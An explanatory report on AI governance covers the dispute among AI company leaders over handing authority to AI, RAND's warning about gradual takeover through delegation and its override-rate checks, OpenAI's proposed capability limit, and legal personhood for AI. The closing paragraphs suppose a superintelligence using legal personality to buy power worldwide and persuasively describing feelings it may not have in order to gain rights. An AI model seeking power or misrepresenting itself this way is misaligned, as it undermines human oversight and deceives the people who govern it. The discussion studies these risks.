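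Even $10 a year is very little. The profit in this example is about four times Nvidia's at its latest quarterly rate, so AI would have to become far more profitable before a fund this size could support anyone. People might gain more from cheaper medicines and services than from any payment.

### The dispute over handing over authority

The law already allows people to delegate some decisions to machines. American law generally treats contracts made by a trading program as the acts of whoever uses the program. Courts are more careful when someone's liberty is at stake. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could consult a program that predicts reoffending, provided they were warned about its limits and did not let it determine the sentence.

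In November 2026, the leaders of AI companies argued about how much authority AI should have. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and often should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Amodei had said in February that where lives or safety depend on a decision, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. The argument for this is that once an AI prevents deaths more reliably than people do, more people will die if we refuse to use it.

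Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman said "I want people to have the agency over the future" and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Dean Ball, who now works for OpenAI, told a Harvard audience that the industry has a "silent consensus" that AI will displace human rule. Ball said people hold this view "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, 2026, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*). In *Handing over humanity* (2026), the writer Ruxandra Teslo recounts a similar comment from an employee of a large AI laboratory, who called rule by AI "not my preferred outcome" but better than everyone dying.

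Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender free will, and wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He opposes letting AI govern, but thinks it should often do whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks.

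The two sides seem closer than their language suggests, since both reject government by AI and both sell products that take over human work. The distinction between governing and doing a task is also hard to maintain. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux warns that millions of sensible decisions to delegate can add up to a situation where "no human is really deciding anything". Boudreaux would track how often people override AI, how long they have to decide and how many kinds of decision AI makes. An override rate that fell from 20 percent to 1 percent might mean the AI had improved or people had stopped checking. An agency could find out which by planting deliberate mistakes and seeing whether people catch them.

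On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how capable AI may become relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they ask developers to agree on this limit and to raise it only after showing that safeguards are adequate. OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control.

They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text (lower is better). If p is the probability the model gave to each word that came next, perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln p. A model that gave two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4. Perplexity is easy to measure, but language models already predicted the next word better than people did in 2022, so it cannot directly show how far a model exceeds human intelligence. Developers can also make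 a model more capable after training it to predict text, by giving it tools or rewarding it for finishing tasks, without improving its perplexity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, adds that the proposal leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check it and what would happen to a company that broke it.

### Could an AI system have legal rights or duties?

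A legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties in law. Companies, some Indian temples and a river in New Zealand are legal persons. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) argues that most countries could make an AI system a legal person, but that none has to and, for now, none should.

One reason to make AI systems legal persons would be convenience, since courts would have someone to hold responsible when no human foresaw what an AI would do. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that advanced robots might become "electronic persons" for this purpose. Chesterman thinks this would help manufacturers at the expense of victims. If a driverless lorry that was its own legal person caused $5 million of damage and owned nothing, its victims would get nothing, while the manufacturer could deny responsibility. Making the manufacturer liable and requiring it to carry insurance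 would compensate victims without creating a new kind of legal person.

An AI might also be made a legal person because it deserved rights for its own sake. Courts in New York refused to treat two chimpanzees as legal persons, partly because chimpanzees cannot take on duties, although babies cannot either and are still legal persons. Chesterman sees no evidence that any AI is conscious, but would reconsider legal personhood if a system showed lasting consciousness, empathy and accountability.

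Chesterman sets out four options for the law. Countries could reserve legal personality for humans and their organisations, or make it a crime to build self-aware or self-copying machines. They could let AI act for people in limited areas such as trading, with a human always liable. They could also adopt an international charter to stop one country from granting or refusing recognition in a way that disrupts the law elsewhere.

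The charter may be the most urgent of these, because other countries would probably recognise a legal person that one country had created. A superintelligence with legal personality in one small state might then be able to own companies and data centres around the world, hire people and sue governments, which might let it buy power instead of seizing it.

Evidence of consciousness would be harder to agree on. Chesterman says people do not understand consciousness even in themselves, so a court would have no accepted test to apply. A superintelligence could describe its feelings persuasively whether or not it had any, and it might have good reason to want the rights.
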